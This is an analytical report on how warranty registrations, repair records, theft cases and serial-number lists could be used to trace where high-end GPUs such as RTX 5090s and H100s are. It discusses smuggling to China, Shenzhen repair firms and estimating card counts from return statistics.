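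These differences make it risky to use a maker's files to compare how many cards are in the United States and Europe. If 100 cards fail in each place, the maker may receive 60 owners' addresses from the United States but only 20 from Europe, because European shops handled most of the claims.

### Mining, AI clusters and the loss of a warranty

During the cryptocurrency boom of the early 2020s, when miners ran gaming cards day and night, some cards came with much shorter warranties. PC Gamer's *Cryptocurrency mining has started eroding graphics card warranties in some territories* reported that MSI had cut the warranty on 19 cards in Russia from the usual 36 months to six. The list started with mining cards but also included gaming models such as an RTX 3070. MSI responded that the change applied only to specific products in Russia and was due to a change in national regulations.

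PC Gamer also found a Gigabyte mining card, the CMP 30HX, on sale in Romania with a 90-day warranty. The card had no video outputs and was built only for miners, so its warranty is weaker evidence of how Gigabyte treated gamers. A short warranty gives an owner less time with a good reason to contact the maker. The Russian RTX 3070's warranty was one-sixth the usual length, so a lack of later claims would be very little evidence of where the card was.

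Gaming cards now generally have three-year warranties again, but many makers exclude mining, and some exclude the uses that matter most for AI. NVIDIA voids the warranty on its own gaming cards if the owner uses them in a data centre or a commercial GPU cluster, and PNY has the same rule for GeForce cards in Europe. GIGABYTE covers its ordinary graphics cards only in desktop PCs. A company that fills a server room with RTX 5090s may therefore have no valid warranty, even in the country where it bought them.

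The company might still file claims. If it sent back one card at a time under employees' names, the maker might not notice that the cards came from a cluster. The maker's records would then include the cards, but they would appear to belong to several gamers. A more cautious company would keep a few spare cards and never contact the maker.

Physical changes to a card make a warranty claim harder to disguise. Khan reported in *GeForce RTX 5090 Reportedly Has Easy Availability In China* that the slimmer server cards made from smuggled RTX 5090s have blower fans. Zotac cancels its European warranty if the owner removes or replaces the fan. Someone who bought a converted Zotac card in Shenzhen would have almost no chance of a free repair, so they would have almost no reason to give Zotac the card's serial number.

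## What repair and return records show

An owner who sends in a card for repair has to give an address where they can get it back. This makes an RMA file better evidence of location than a registration form, where giving a false address has little consequence for the owner. The file is often more recent too, because a card can break at any time during its warranty. But RMA files cover only a small share of cards, because few cards break and many of those that do never go back to the maker.

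### From the request to the replacement

If an RTX 5090 fails in Denver and its owner goes directly to the maker, the repair record starts with a form. For example, *New RMA Request*, from Biostar, a smaller maker of motherboards and graphics cards, asks for the owner's name, full address, phone number and email, the product's model and serial number, where and when the owner bought it, and what is wrong with it.

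The owner then has to prove the purchase. GALAX, a board partner, asks for a receipt showing the date, place and price. ZOTAC's *How to apply for product registration or RMA / Repair* explains that staff may be able to find a copy uploaded at registration if the owner has lost the receipt. A complete file can therefore link the first sale and the registration to the person who has the card now.

Once the maker approves the request, it sends the owner an RMA number and the owner ships the card. The carrier's tracking data should show where it collected the parcel, which is harder to fake than an address on a form. But the carrier holds that data, and the maker may keep only the tracking number.

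Technicians then inspect the card. Like Gigabyte, ASRock (2023) rejects cards with an illegible serial label. ASUS's *[Graphic Card] Customer Induced Damage (CID) criteria* has photographs of damage that rules out warranty service, including scratched circuits, corrosion and missing components. If technicians photograph the cards they receive, an investigator could use the photographs to check whether a serial number was on the card, or whether someone had removed its GPU.

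A refused claim can be almost as useful for tracing a card as an accepted one, because the maker has handled the card and usually has to send it back. Tom's Hardware's *Zotac denies RTX 5070 Ti fan related RMA* reports that Zotac refused a claim for a noisy fan on a three-month-old card because of cracks in the circuit board, which it blamed on handling or transport. Zotac later offered to dispose of the card. If an owner accepts such an offer and nobody records the disposal, an analyst will go on counting a card that no longer exists.

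| Part of the file | Location it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return address | Where the owner can receive a parcel | It may be a friend's or a freight company's |
| Proof of purchase | The shop that sold the card | The card may have moved since |
| Tracking of the faulty card | Where the carrier collected it | A shop may have posted it |
| Serial number | Region of first sale, through the shipment record | The region may be years out of date |
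| Fault and photographs | None directly, though they may hint at how the owner used the card | Most faults have several possible causes |
| Delivery of the replacement | Where someone accepted it | The recipient may forward it |

Makers don't publish their RMA databases, but two exposed theirs by accident in 2024. CyberInsider's *MSI data exposure compromises over 600000 warranty records* describes a table of MSI's repair tickets that anyone could find with a search engine. The table went back to 2017, contained names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase details, and had an export button. An MSI analyst could therefore have sorted seven years of claims by address without building a new tool.

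Have I Been Pwned's *MSI Data Breach* (2025) counted 250,000 different email addresses in the exposed data. The data contained more than 600,000 records, an average of at least two per address. Businesses that return many products could explain this ratio, but so could a system that creates several records for one claim. The figures also cover MSI's other products, so they don't show how many graphics cards were returned.

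Digital Trends' *Why the Zotac data breach is such a huge concern* reports that the breach exposed more than 20,000 entries, with serial numbers and RMA records detailed enough to follow the history of individual products. heise online's *Zotac breakdown* adds that the exposed files included customers' receipts, with their home addresses, and Zotac's invoices to American resellers, which listed the cards the resellers had bought. Zotac evidently had much of the information needed to trace a card, though it may have been scattered across documents rather than held in one database that staff could search by serial number.

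### When the seller sends the card back

The return address is much less useful when a shop handles the claim, which GIGABYTE, GALAX and other makers encourage. Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer, deals with the makers on its customers' behalf. According to its *These product groups generate the most warranty claims*, service centres chosen by the makers generally handle the claims, but the retailer can often have a replacement sent out after a quick check.

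Suppose ten people in ten Swiss towns return RTX 5090s to one shop, which forwards them to the maker. The maker may record the shop's address for all ten cards, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the cards were all used in one place. Only the shop would have the ten home addresses. If the shop sends the cards through a distributor that ships returns monthly, the maker will also record them several weeks late.

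A card maker can identify some returns from business partners if it records who opened them. MSI's *Gaming Gear Support* page lists one RMA form for the public and another for business partners, so MSI could set the partners' returns aside before looking for unusual addresses. System builders are harder to identify. The exposed MSI records included tickets from StarForge Systems, which builds gaming PCs. A builder that returns twelve identical cards could look the same in the records as a company that runs twelve in a server room, so an investigator would have to find out what the business does.

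Regional warranty limits can make records similarly misleading. Intel tells Arc card owners who are abroad to claim from the country of purchase, so the claim record may show the address of a relative who posted the card for them.

### What a replacement does to the trail

If the maker replaces the Denver card instead of repairing it, the owner gets a card that has a different serial number and was never sold by a distributor or shop. If the RMA file lists both numbers, the maker can link the new card to the old one and has a recent delivery address for it. If the file lists only the old number, a customs officer who later finds the replacement may learn only that it went to a repair centre.

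Makers probably record the serial numbers of both the original card and its replacement in most cases. ZOTAC gives a replacement only the time left on the original warranty, and NVIDIA has the same rule for its own cards. To apply this rule, staff need to connect the replacement to the original card's purchase date. But they could do that through the owner's account without pairing the two serial numbers, and a search for either number alone might then miss the connection.

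NVIDIA's warranty terms allow it to supply refurbished cards as replacements, so the faulty card from Denver might go to another customer in Toronto after repair. Its serial number would then appear in two RMA files with different addresses. Both addresses would be accurate for their dates, but an analyst who counted addresses instead of serial numbers would count the card twice.

A few replacements leave the owner with two cards for a while. EVGA's *RMA Process* describes an advanced option in which EVGA ships the new card first and the owner has 14 days to get the old one back to EVGA. The owner pays a deposit through PayPal, based on the list price, plus an extra hold that EVGA introduced because of fraud and market conditions. When a card sells for far more than its list price, as the RTX 5090 has in China, the deposit alone would give owners little reason to return a card that a repairer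 could fix. The extra hold makes keeping the old card less tempting, and the payment is another record of who the owner is.

### How often cards come back

In January 2026, Puget Systems, an American workstation builder, published failure rates for the hardware it sold in 2025. Among the consumer graphics cards it sold, Nvidia's Founders Edition cards had the lowest rate, at 0.25%, followed by ASUS at 0.40% and PNY at 0.45%. Puget published rates for only the most reliable brands, so the average for all its consumer cards must have been higher.

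Puget Systems gave no sample sizes for these brands, so the ranking could be based on very few failures. One failure in 400 cards is 0.25%, one in 250 is 0.40%, and one in 222 is 0.45%. The actual counts are probably larger, but a difference of one or two failures might still have changed the order.

The rates also combine cards that failed in Puget Systems' own tests with cards that failed after customers received them. If a card fails before the workstation ships, its RMA file would show where the builder's workshop is. Puget Systems tries to avoid unreliable products, which lowers its rates, but it sometimes rejects parts that an ordinary buyer would accept, which raises them. It's therefore hard to tell how its rates compare with a typical shop's.

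The professional cards Puget Systems sold also had very low failure rates, except for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition, which uses a lot of power. Puget didn't publish a rate for that card. It counted one failure among its other RTX PRO Blackwell cards and four among cards from the older Ada generation, but it sold more than four times as many of the Ada cards. If powerful cards, which matter most for AI, do break more often, they will make up a larger share of RMA files than of sales.

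Digitec Galaxus publishes a different measure, the warranty score, which its *Details on the warranty score and return rate* defines as the share of a brand's products for which customers make a warranty claim within two years. It shows a score only for brands with more than 300 comparable products sold. In early 2023, Digital Trends reported a score of 1.8% for Gigabyte graphics cards, which it considered surprisingly high. HotHardware's *GPU And Motherboard Failure Rates At Swiss PC Store* reported no warranty returns for Dell's cards.

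| Seller | Period | Brand | Rate | Cards sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puget Systems | 2025 | Nvidia Founders Edition | 0.25% failed | Not published |
| Puget Systems | 2025 | ASUS | 0.40% failed | Not published |
| Puget Systems | 2025 | PNY | 0.45% failed | Not published |
| Digitec Galaxus | Two years to early 2023 | Gigabyte | 1.8% had a warranty claim | Over 300 |
| Digitec Galaxus | Two years to early 2023 | Dell | No warranty claims | Over 300 |

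Dell's record of no claims is limited evidence of reliability, because a shop that sold 300 cards with a true claim rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. Gigabyte's 1.8% may be too low as a two-year rate, because Digitec Galaxus uses only the last 24 months of data, which includes cards sold too recently to have had much time to break. If sales were steady, the average card in the sample had been in use for about a year, and the rate over two full years might be closer to 3.6%.

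Digitec Galaxus also publishes a return rate, but it would be the wrong number to use here because it includes returns from customers who changed their minds. The company tries to resell those products. If it resells a card, its records may link one serial number to two buyers, only the second of whom has the card.

At a claim rate of 1.8%, a thousand cards would lead to 18 claims, and a company with 64 cards would make about one. RMA files would therefore cover only a few per cent of the cards in a place, even if every owner of a broken card returned it to the maker.

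### Interruptions in a data centre

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of how often GPUs fail while training AI models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, and attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If Meta had returned a different GPU to its supplier after each of those 220 interruptions, it would have returned 1.3% of the GPUs in that time, or about 9% a year.

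There were probably fewer returns than interruptions. All the GPUs in such a run work in step, so one fault can stop the whole job even if the GPU works again after a restart. The same GPU can also cause several interruptions. Meta's software handled most interruptions automatically, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. An operator can move the job to a spare server within minutes and decide weeks later whether to send anything back.

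When a datacenter operator makes a warranty claim, the server maker may get a single request for dozens of GPUs, or send a technician to the site. Either would leave much better evidence of location than a gamer's warranty return, and a technician has to know which building to visit. Even if only 2% of its GPUs needed replacing each year, a cluster the size of Meta's would need more than 300 replacements. A company with smuggled H100s would also need replacements but couldn't safely ask the official supplier for them.

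### Repairs the maker never sees

Some cards that reach independent repairers are beyond repair. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* reports on a buyer whose second-hand ASUS card produced no picture. A repairer opened it and found that someone had removed the GPU and the memory. He said his shop receives RTX 4090s in this state all the time.

GamersNexus interviewed a person in the United States who buys graphics cards, strips them and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies, in violation of US export law. This practice may help explain where stripped boards come from. Nothing connects that person to the eBay card, and a stripped board could equally be left over from a repair. But a seller who disposes of many empty boards is worth investigating.

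If a repairer recorded the serial number of every stripped board, an investigator could ask ASUS which distributor had received each one, and might find that many had come through the same shop. The repairer's customers could also name the sellers. ASUS would not know that the boards had been stripped unless their owners had tried to claim on the warranty, and it would have refused those claims because of the missing parts.

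### The repair firms in Shenzhen

The largest known group of unseen repairs is in China. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, put the number of specialist repair firms at around a dozen. That estimate came from two of the firms, both in Shenzhen, which said they mostly repaired H100s but also A100s and other chips.

One firm's owners had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before they started on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was strong enough that they set up a separate company, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. It advertised a test room with space for 256 servers, where it could reproduce the conditions in a customer's data centre. The other firm had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged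 about 10% of the GPU's original price.

The repair work included testing software, fixing fans, diagnosing board and memory faults, and replacing broken parts. Buying, selling and repairing restricted Nvidia GPUs is legal in China, but Nvidia can't legally repair or replace them there. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that only the company and its authorized partners could provide the support customers need, and called using restricted products without it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically."

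Prices suggest that repairing an H100 can be worthwhile. An eight-GPU server with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, cost more than 1 million yuan, or about 125,000 yuan per GPU. An owner could repair an H100 for less than a sixth of that per-GPU price. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to discourage customers from relying on smuggled hardware.

These firms could repair only a fraction of the smuggled chips each year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought about 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The two firms that spoke to Reuters could repair at most 8,400 chips a year, or 1.8% of the central estimate. If all twelve firms had the same average capacity, they could repair about 50,000 a year, or 11%. That figure is probably too high, since reporters are more likely to find the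 bigger firms.

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. Taken literally, that would mean 93,000 to 233,000 repairs a year once the 466,000 chips had aged, far more than a dozen such firms could handle. But most of the chips were still fairly new in 2025, and repairers have an interest in making breakdowns sound common. Meta's interruptions suggest a lower figure, at most about 42,000 a year if each one required a repair. None of these numbers is precise enough to check Epoch AI's estimate, but they suggest that the repair firms could receive a large share of the GPUs that fail.

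Repair firms' records could reveal more than a manufacturer's return (RMA) files. A firm that tests a repaired GPU in a server can read its serial number and UUID with Nvidia's own software. It also needs to know whom to bill and where to return the hardware. If the firm kept those details, they would show an H100's recent location and probably its owner. An A100 or RTX 4090 may have arrived lawfully before the ban.

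A repair firm may know that a GPU came from a data centre in Zhengzhou but not how it reached China, while the server maker may know only that it sold the same GPU to a company in Malaysia. If an investigator could match the serial numbers in the two sets of records, they would have both ends of the smuggling route. Many GPUs with the same first buyer would point to a diversion scheme.

These firms also serve a different group of owners than the makers do. Warranty terms exclude companies that run gaming cards in server rooms, while the Shenzhen firms depend on customers who run GPUs around the clock. A customer that sends in 40 H100s in a month almost certainly has many more. A count based on the firms' records would overrepresent large clusters and miss owners who keep spares or employ their own technicians.

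A GPU repaired in Shenzhen may have been running outside China. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that a Shenzhen vendor was also selling to Russians and Iranians. If such buyers return faulty GPUs to the vendor, a repair firm might record only the vendor's address, just as a European manufacturer's records might show only the shop's address.

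The records would be difficult to get, because the firms that spoke to Reuters insisted on anonymity to avoid attention from either government. The firms may also have reasons to keep poor records. GamersNexus found repairers who rebuild GPUs by hand with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. If a firm moves a GPU to another board, it would have to record both the old and new serial numbers to keep the GPU traceable, and its customers might not want it to do so.

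## Tracing cards whose serial numbers are already known

Thefts are a useful test of tracing missing cards by serial number, because the victim usually knows which cards are missing and wants others to look for them. After two large thefts, one in California and one in Brazil, a few cards turned up because their serial numbers were on a list. Finding cards that a company has bought in order to hide them would be harder.

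### A truckload of EVGA cards

On 29 October 2021, thieves stole a shipment of EVGA's RTX 30-series cards from a truck travelling from San Francisco to the company's distribution centre in Southern California. EVGA posted its *Notice of Stolen EVGA GeForce RTX 30-Series Graphics Cards* four days later. The cards' list prices ranged from $329.99 to $1,959.99. EVGA didn't disclose how many were on the truck.

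EVGA flagged the stolen cards' serial numbers in its warranty database and refused to register the cards or honour their warranties. Anyone could check a number on its warranty page. Law (2022) wrote in *Stolen EVGA GeForce RTX 30 Series Graphics Cards Resurface* that EVGA had published a list of the numbers, but EVGA's notice offers only the lookup. Volunteers could have searched online adverts for numbers on a published list, whereas the lookup requires a number to enter, which usually means having the card or its box.

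Some users of EVGA's forum asked the company to publish the numbers for this reason. Another user wanted EVGA to let people register stolen cards, so that the police could visit them. EVGA would then have learned a name and perhaps an address, but probably those of an innocent buyer, and other buyers would have been left to believe that their cards were fine. Another suggestion was to have the next driver update check for the numbers. This would probably have missed most of the cards, because software can't read a serial number from most gaming cards.

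By 12 January 2022, 75 days after the theft, the lookup had identified some of the stolen cards in Vietnam. Notebookcheck's *A stolen truckload of EVGA GeForce RTX 30 GPUs turns up* reports that one person tried to register an RTX 3080 Ti from the shop NCPC Vietnam, while Law describes several gamers who found out when they checked their warranties. According to PC Gamer's *GPUs stolen in California truck heist turn up in Vietnam retailer*, one customer had bought two RTX 3080 Ti cards and had the same problem with both. Buyers identified at least two stolen cards, and perhaps only a handful, out of an unknown total.

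The buyers had some warning, because the shop offered its own one-month warranty instead of EVGA's one to three years. But Law reports that a month is apparently normal for cards sold under the table in Vietnam, so a customer used to that market might not have been suspicious.

NCPC Vietnam apologised and offered refunds, and its wholesaler recalled the shipment it had sent the shop. A few serial numbers had led to a shop, and through it to a wholesaler with a whole shipment of suspect cards. An investigator with access to the wholesaler's invoices might have found many more cards than the buyers did. But the press reports don't name the wholesaler or its supplier, or explain how the cards crossed the Pacific. The recall may even have made the remaining cards harder to find, because it sent them back to a company that nobody had publicly identified.

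From its own shipment records, EVGA could have traced these cards only as far as the road to its warehouse. The buyers supplied the evidence that the cards were in Vietnam.

### Two pallets at Guarulhos airport

The second theft was of two pallets of Zotac RTX 5090s, a card that matters more for AI. They disappeared on 21 September 2026 from the cargo terminal at Guarulhos, São Paulo's main international airport. They belonged to Oderço, a Brazilian distributor that had imported them from the United States. RedeTV!'s *Carga milionária de componentes eletrônicos desaparece em aeroporto de São Paulo* (2026) valued them at about 2.5 million reais at cost price, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 shipment worth $470,000 goes missing in Brazilian airport* converts to roughly $470,000.

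The police learned of the theft three days later. According to the police report, as summarised in Diário do Centro do Mundo's *O roubo milionário no Aeroporto de Guarulhos que terminou em anúncio* (2026), security cameras filmed two forklift operators moving the load without authorization. A third man allegedly released it in the computer system before it left on a truck. All three suspects worked for a contractor at the airport. If the allegation is right, the airport's system recorded the theft as an ordinary collection, and anyone relying on it alone would have concluded that the cards had gone to their owner.

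Oderço's president made the loss public in a video on 17 October. Five days later, 31 days after the theft, Tom's Hardware's *GPUs from Nvidia RTX 5090 stolen $470,000 shipment from Brazil airport* reported that a card linked to the shipment had appeared for sale online. HardverFokusz.hu's *Elloptak két raklapnyi RTX 5090 videokártyát* (2026), which relays a Brazilian television report, adds that the card was listed on the classifieds site OLX for 32,000 reais and that its serial number matched one of the imported cards. The advert later disappeared. Tróia's *Gráfica RTX 5090 roubada surge à venda em plataforma online* (2026) reports that the seller had shown the serial number in the advert by mistake.

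The reports leave unclear who compared the advert with the list. Oderço probably had the serial numbers in its import papers or could get them from Zotac. The match required no registration, warranty check or repair. Someone only had to see a photograph and have a list to compare it with, so the publicity may have helped.

The price probably wouldn't have made a buyer suspicious, because it was only about 9% below the Brazilian average for an RTX 5090. That average, 35,000 reais, comes from a report reprinted in Jornal 24 Horas' *Carga de GPUs RTX 5090 avaliada em R$ 2,5 milhões desaparece* (2026).

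Oderço didn't disclose how many cards it had lost. Giannotti (2026), in *Carga milionária de RTX 5090 desaparece misteriosamente no aeroporto de Guarulhos*, guessed that two pallets could hold more than 400. But the police report lists the load's weight as 423.6 kg, which would leave little more than 1 kg for each card and its box. MSI's *GeForce RTX™ 5090 32G SUPRIM OC* page lists a boxed weight of 3.695 kg. At that weight per card, the Guarulhos load would have contained about 115 cards. The true number would be lower if the police figure includes the pallets, and higher if Zotac's cards are lighter than MSI's.

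Dividing the load's value of 2.5 million reais by the average shop price gives a rough count of 71 cards. Distributors normally pay less than the shop price, so the real number should be higher. Around 100 cards is a reasonable estimate, so the one card traced through the serial number in the advert was about 1% of the load.

On 8 November, Qué!'s *Aparece a la venta la RTX 5090 robada en el atraco* (2026) reported that the seller had gone free and that the rest of the load was still missing. It isn't publicly known whether the seller was involved in the theft or had bought the card from someone else, or whether the other cards are still together or even intact. Khan's *eBay Reseller Receives Returned GeForce RTX 5090 Without The GPU* describes a $4,000 Zotac card that a customer returned without its GPU and memory chips.

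These two cases probably make the method look better than it is, because a theft returns to the news when a card turns up and is soon forgotten if none do. They show that a stolen card can be found using a list of serial numbers, but not how often this happens.

### Cards that someone bought in order to hide them

EVGA and Oderço each lost an entire shipment, so every serial number in it belonged on the list, and both companies noticed the loss quickly. By contrast, a supplier that sells to a front company has no reason to flag the cards until someone discovers the deception, because the sale looks like any other.

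Investigators could then build a list of serial numbers from the supplier's files, but they might start late. In the EarthMade case, a list started on the day of the arrest would have come about two years after the alleged purchases. Gaming cards are even harder to trace if a smuggler buys them one at a time from many shops, because some of those shops won't have recorded serial numbers.

Once a list of serial numbers exists, it is fairly easy to let the public check it. EVGA used its existing warranty page, and several other makers run similar pages. But a smuggler could also use a public page to look up every card in a crate, sell the unflagged ones normally and pass the flagged ones to buyers who don't care about a warranty. A public warning made sense for EVGA, which had customers to protect, but an enforcement agency might prefer a hidden flag that alerts the maker without telling the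 person who enters the number.

The biggest difference is who has the cards. The buyers in Vietnam wanted a valid warranty and apparently didn't know to avoid EVGA's website. A company that has smuggled in RTX 5090s for AI training knows to avoid the maker's website, and can tell its staff never to register a card, contact the maker or post a photograph of a label.

Thieves also usually sell to many people, which makes a match more likely. If 100 stolen cards go to 100 separate buyers, each with a 1% chance of revealing a serial number, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If one company holds all 100 cards and has a 1% chance of failing to keep its serial numbers secret, the chance of a match is only about 1%, because every card depends on the same company's care. Real buyers and companies won't fit these figures exactly, but a list of serial numbers is clearly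 much better at finding scattered cards than at finding many cards held by one owner.

Investigators could still discover a hidden concentration of cards after its owner sells them. A company that replaces its RTX 5090s with newer hardware may sell the old ones to a trader, who sells them to gamers. Those gamers would have the same reasons to check a warranty as the buyers in Vietnam did. If several flagged cards turned up within a few weeks and their owners all named the same trader, investigators might be able to trace the cards back to the company, but only after it had finished using them.

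The same could happen earlier if an employee stole and sold a card, or the company sold a few spares. An inspector can't rely on such mistakes, but keeping a list active for years takes little effort and allows time for one to happen.

### How often gun traces succeed

Police in the United States use serial numbers to trace guns on a much larger scale. They can send the details of a gun found at a crime scene to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the agency that enforces federal gun laws. The ATF asks the maker which wholesaler received the gun, then asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and finally asks the dealer for the customer's name. The similar lookup for a graphics card leads to its distributor, but a gun trace goes two steps further, to the dealer and the customer. Federal law makes this possible by requiring licensed dealers to record each gun's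 serial number with the buyer's name and to answer trace requests within 24 hours.

The ATF has reported that it identified a buyer for roughly three quarters of the guns that police recovered in the United States and submitted for tracing from 2017 to 2021. If every trace had three equally reliable links, each link would have worked about 91% of the time, since 0.91³ is about 0.75. Traces can fail because a criminal has filed off the serial number, an officer has copied it wrongly, the gun is too old, or a dealer's records are missing.

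Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, works without a law like this. Its investigators photograph the markings on weapons and components and ask the makers where they sent them, but a foreign company can decline to answer. Many electronic components carry only a date or batch code, so even a helpful maker may only be able to name several possible buyers. A graphics card maker could also refuse to answer someone without legal powers, though the card should at least have its own serial number.

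Traces of gaming cards would probably succeed less often than gun traces, mainly because shops often couldn't name the buyer. Suppose, for illustration, that the maker can name the distributor for 95% of cards, the distributor can name the shop for 70% of those, and the shop can name the buyer for 30% of those. Only about 20% of traces would reach a buyer. Perfect records at the maker would raise that to just 21%, while shops that could name 60% of their buyers would raise it to 40%. Better record-keeping by shops would probably help more than better record-keeping by makers, who already have the best records in the chain.

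Even a successful gun trace normally ends with the first retail buyer, who may have sold the gun years before the police found it. Federal law doesn't generally require a private seller to record the sale. Tracing an RTX 5090 would likewise lead to the customer who bought it new, who may not be the person who has it now.

The ATF's three quarters also can't be compared directly with the 1% at Guarulhos, because police start a trace with the gun in hand and want to know where it came from, while Oderço wanted to know where its cards had gone. A customs officer who has seized a crate of RTX 5090s is in the same position as the police, and could reasonably hope to trace many of the cards at least as far as a distributor. A treaty inspector with a list of 100 missing cards is in Oderço's position, and may have to wait for one of them to turn up.

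## Estimating how complete and how biased the records are

An analyst can estimate how many RTX 5090s are in a country from registrations or repair files only by knowing what share of the country's cards those records cover. No maker appears to have published that share for graphics cards. Safety regulators have measured it for other products, because a company that recalls a dangerous tumble dryer can write only to the owners whose addresses it has.

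### How many owners register

The most reliable figures come from counting products rather than asking people what they remember. Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards did this in two trials with appliance makers. Its *Trials to increase rates of consumer product registration* (2023) reports that owners registered 23% of 16,233 Whirlpool tumble dryers online, but only 8% of 59,081 Beko fridges and washing machines.

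These counts leave out telephone registrations, which make up about 60% of the total according to the firm that handles registration for both makers. If that share held for both brands, owners registered about 57% of the dryers and 19% of the Beko machines. The Beko rate could have been at most 28%, even if each of the 12,047 calls to Beko's phone lines had registered a different machine.

Surveys give figures in the same range. *Consumer attitudes to product safety* (2020), a study for the UK's business ministry, BEIS, found that 53% of recent buyers of large kitchen appliances had registered them. The rate was 30% for other electrical appliances, 11% for baby products and 2% for toys. Such surveys are limited by what people remember. Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service's *Register your appliances to keep your home safe* (2026) cites one in which a fifth of respondents couldn't remember whether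 they had registered their large appliances.

American law requires makers of cribs, strollers and similar products to put a registration card in every box. Even so, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) *Staff Report to Congress Pursuant to Section 104(d)* (2016) found that, across 18 recalls, an average of 13% of buyers had registered, with a range from 1% to 45%. Only 16 of the 37 companies CPSC contacted returned its form, and CPSC cautions against applying the results to the whole industry.

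Buyers are more likely to register expensive products. An old letter from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reports that buyers returned about half of the warranty cards for expensive appliances but as few as 10% for items costing $10 to $35. Schoettle and Sivak (2015), in *Consumer Preferences Regarding Product Registration*, surveyed 522 American adults, 78% of whom said they were more likely to register an expensive product. Among people aged 60 or over, 41% always or usually registered what they bought, compared with 19% of those under 30. An RTX 5090 is expensive, but its buyers are probably younger than buyers of household appliances, and most makers honour its basic warranty without registration, so fewer buyers may register it than its price would suggest.

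The sales channel can affect registration even more. Safety+Health's *Flaws in tire registration, recalls can lead to crashes, NTSB says* summarises *Selected Issues in Passenger Vehicle Tire Safety* (2015) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Dealers controlled by tire makers registered almost all the tires they sold, while independent dealers, where most people buy tires, registered 10%. Zotac's automatic registration in its own American shop probably had a similar effect.

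Small changes to the packaging also affect the registration rate. When OPSS added a leaflet and its own message to Beko's registration materials, online registrations rose from about 5% of machines to 11%. A better leaflet could likewise double a graphics card maker's registrations in a country, even if no more cards arrived there.

A registration rate between 10% and 50% seems a reasonable guess for a brand that rewards registration. At those rates, 4,000 registrations from a country would mean 8,000 to 40,000 cards there. Nvidia's Founders Edition cards have no registration step, so there would be no registrations for them however many cards the country had.

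### What warranty statisticians have learned

Companies have to set money aside for future repairs, so statisticians have spent decades identifying what warranty records leave out. Wu's *A review on coarse warranty data and analysis* sorts these gaps into types, three of which matter here.

The first gap in the records is the date of sale. *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (2018) treats sales as "hidden events", because the warranty starts when a customer buys the product and the maker typically doesn't hear about it. Ye and Ng (2014), in *On analysis of incomplete field failure data*, point out that a unit nobody has returned may be in use or still in a retailer's warehouse. Their model, fitted to data on a car part, implies that half the parts took more than five months to sell after shipment. Popular graphics cards surely sell faster, but an analyst who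 treats every shipped card as a card in use will count some that are still unsold.

Reporting delays also hide recent failures. According to Wu, some makers check claims before entering them in the database, which usually takes less than three months, and some owners put up with a minor fault until the warranty is about to end. The latest quarter of any repair file will therefore show too few failures. The simplest remedy is to leave that quarter out, although this makes the estimate less current.

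Some owners never report a failure at all. Wang, Ye and colleagues, in *Analysis of Field Return Data With Failed-But-Not-Reported Events*, suggest that people may have moved on to a newer model or may find it easier to buy a replacement than to wait for a repair. Their example is a home and office appliance with a two-year warranty. Some units had sensors and an internet connection, so the maker learned of every failure whether or not the owner complained. (To protect the company, the researchers simulated the data from results for a real product.)

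Of 1,105 tracked units, 115 failed, or 10.4%. Owners of 5,126 untracked units reported 490 failures, or 9.6%. If both groups were equally reliable, owners reported about 92% of failures. But the fitted curve shows reporting falling with age, from almost all failures in the first year to about 55% by the end of the second, though with wide uncertainty. Graphics cards also go out of date quickly, so a maker may hear about most RTX 5090s that fail in their first year and far fewer of those that fail in their third.

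In BEIS's survey, only 30% of people who had experienced a safety issue or defect with a product had contacted the manufacturer, while 27% had contacted the retailer and 34% had returned the product. OPSS's *Your voice matters* (2026) reports that the share who took some action rose from 75% to 90% over eight waves of a later survey, but throwing the product away can count as action. These surveys cover many cheap products, and owners of a graphics card worth thousands of dollars would probably try harder.

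Products can also leave service without the maker knowing, as when someone strips a card for its GPU. *Assessing Risk of a Serious Failure Mode Based on Limited Field Data* (Xu, Hong and Meeker, 2015) presents a method for predicting failures that allows for both such retirements and late reports.

### An estimate from returns

Suppose a board partner receives 300 broken RTX 5090s from one country in a year. The number depends on how many of its cards are there (N), the share that fail in a year (f), and the share of failures that reach the maker (c). If R is the number of returns, then R = N × f × c, and the analyst can turn this round to get

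N = R / (f × c)

If 3% of the partner's cards fail each year and half of the failures are returned to it, 300 returns in a year imply that the country has 300 / (0.03 × 0.5) = 20,000 of its cards. If only a quarter of the failures are returned, the country has 40,000. The repair file doesn't show which estimate is right.

A 3% failure rate is somewhat high. HotHardware reported that the worst graphics card brand at the Swiss shop had a 2.5% failure rate within two years, or between 1.25% and 2.5% a year, depending on how long the average card had been in use. If f is 1.5%, both estimates double, to 40,000 and 80,000.

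The failure rate can also change quickly. PC Gamer's *Nvidia spent 1003 percent more on warranty claims in 2025* (2026) reports that Nvidia's claims rose from about 0.2% of product sales early in the year to 0.9% in the last quarter. Those percentages reflect the cost of claims rather than the number of failures, so a few expensive repairs could change them a lot. But if failures had risen in the same proportion, an analyst who applied the early-2025 rate to returns from the last quarter would have estimated about 4.5 times the actual number of cards.

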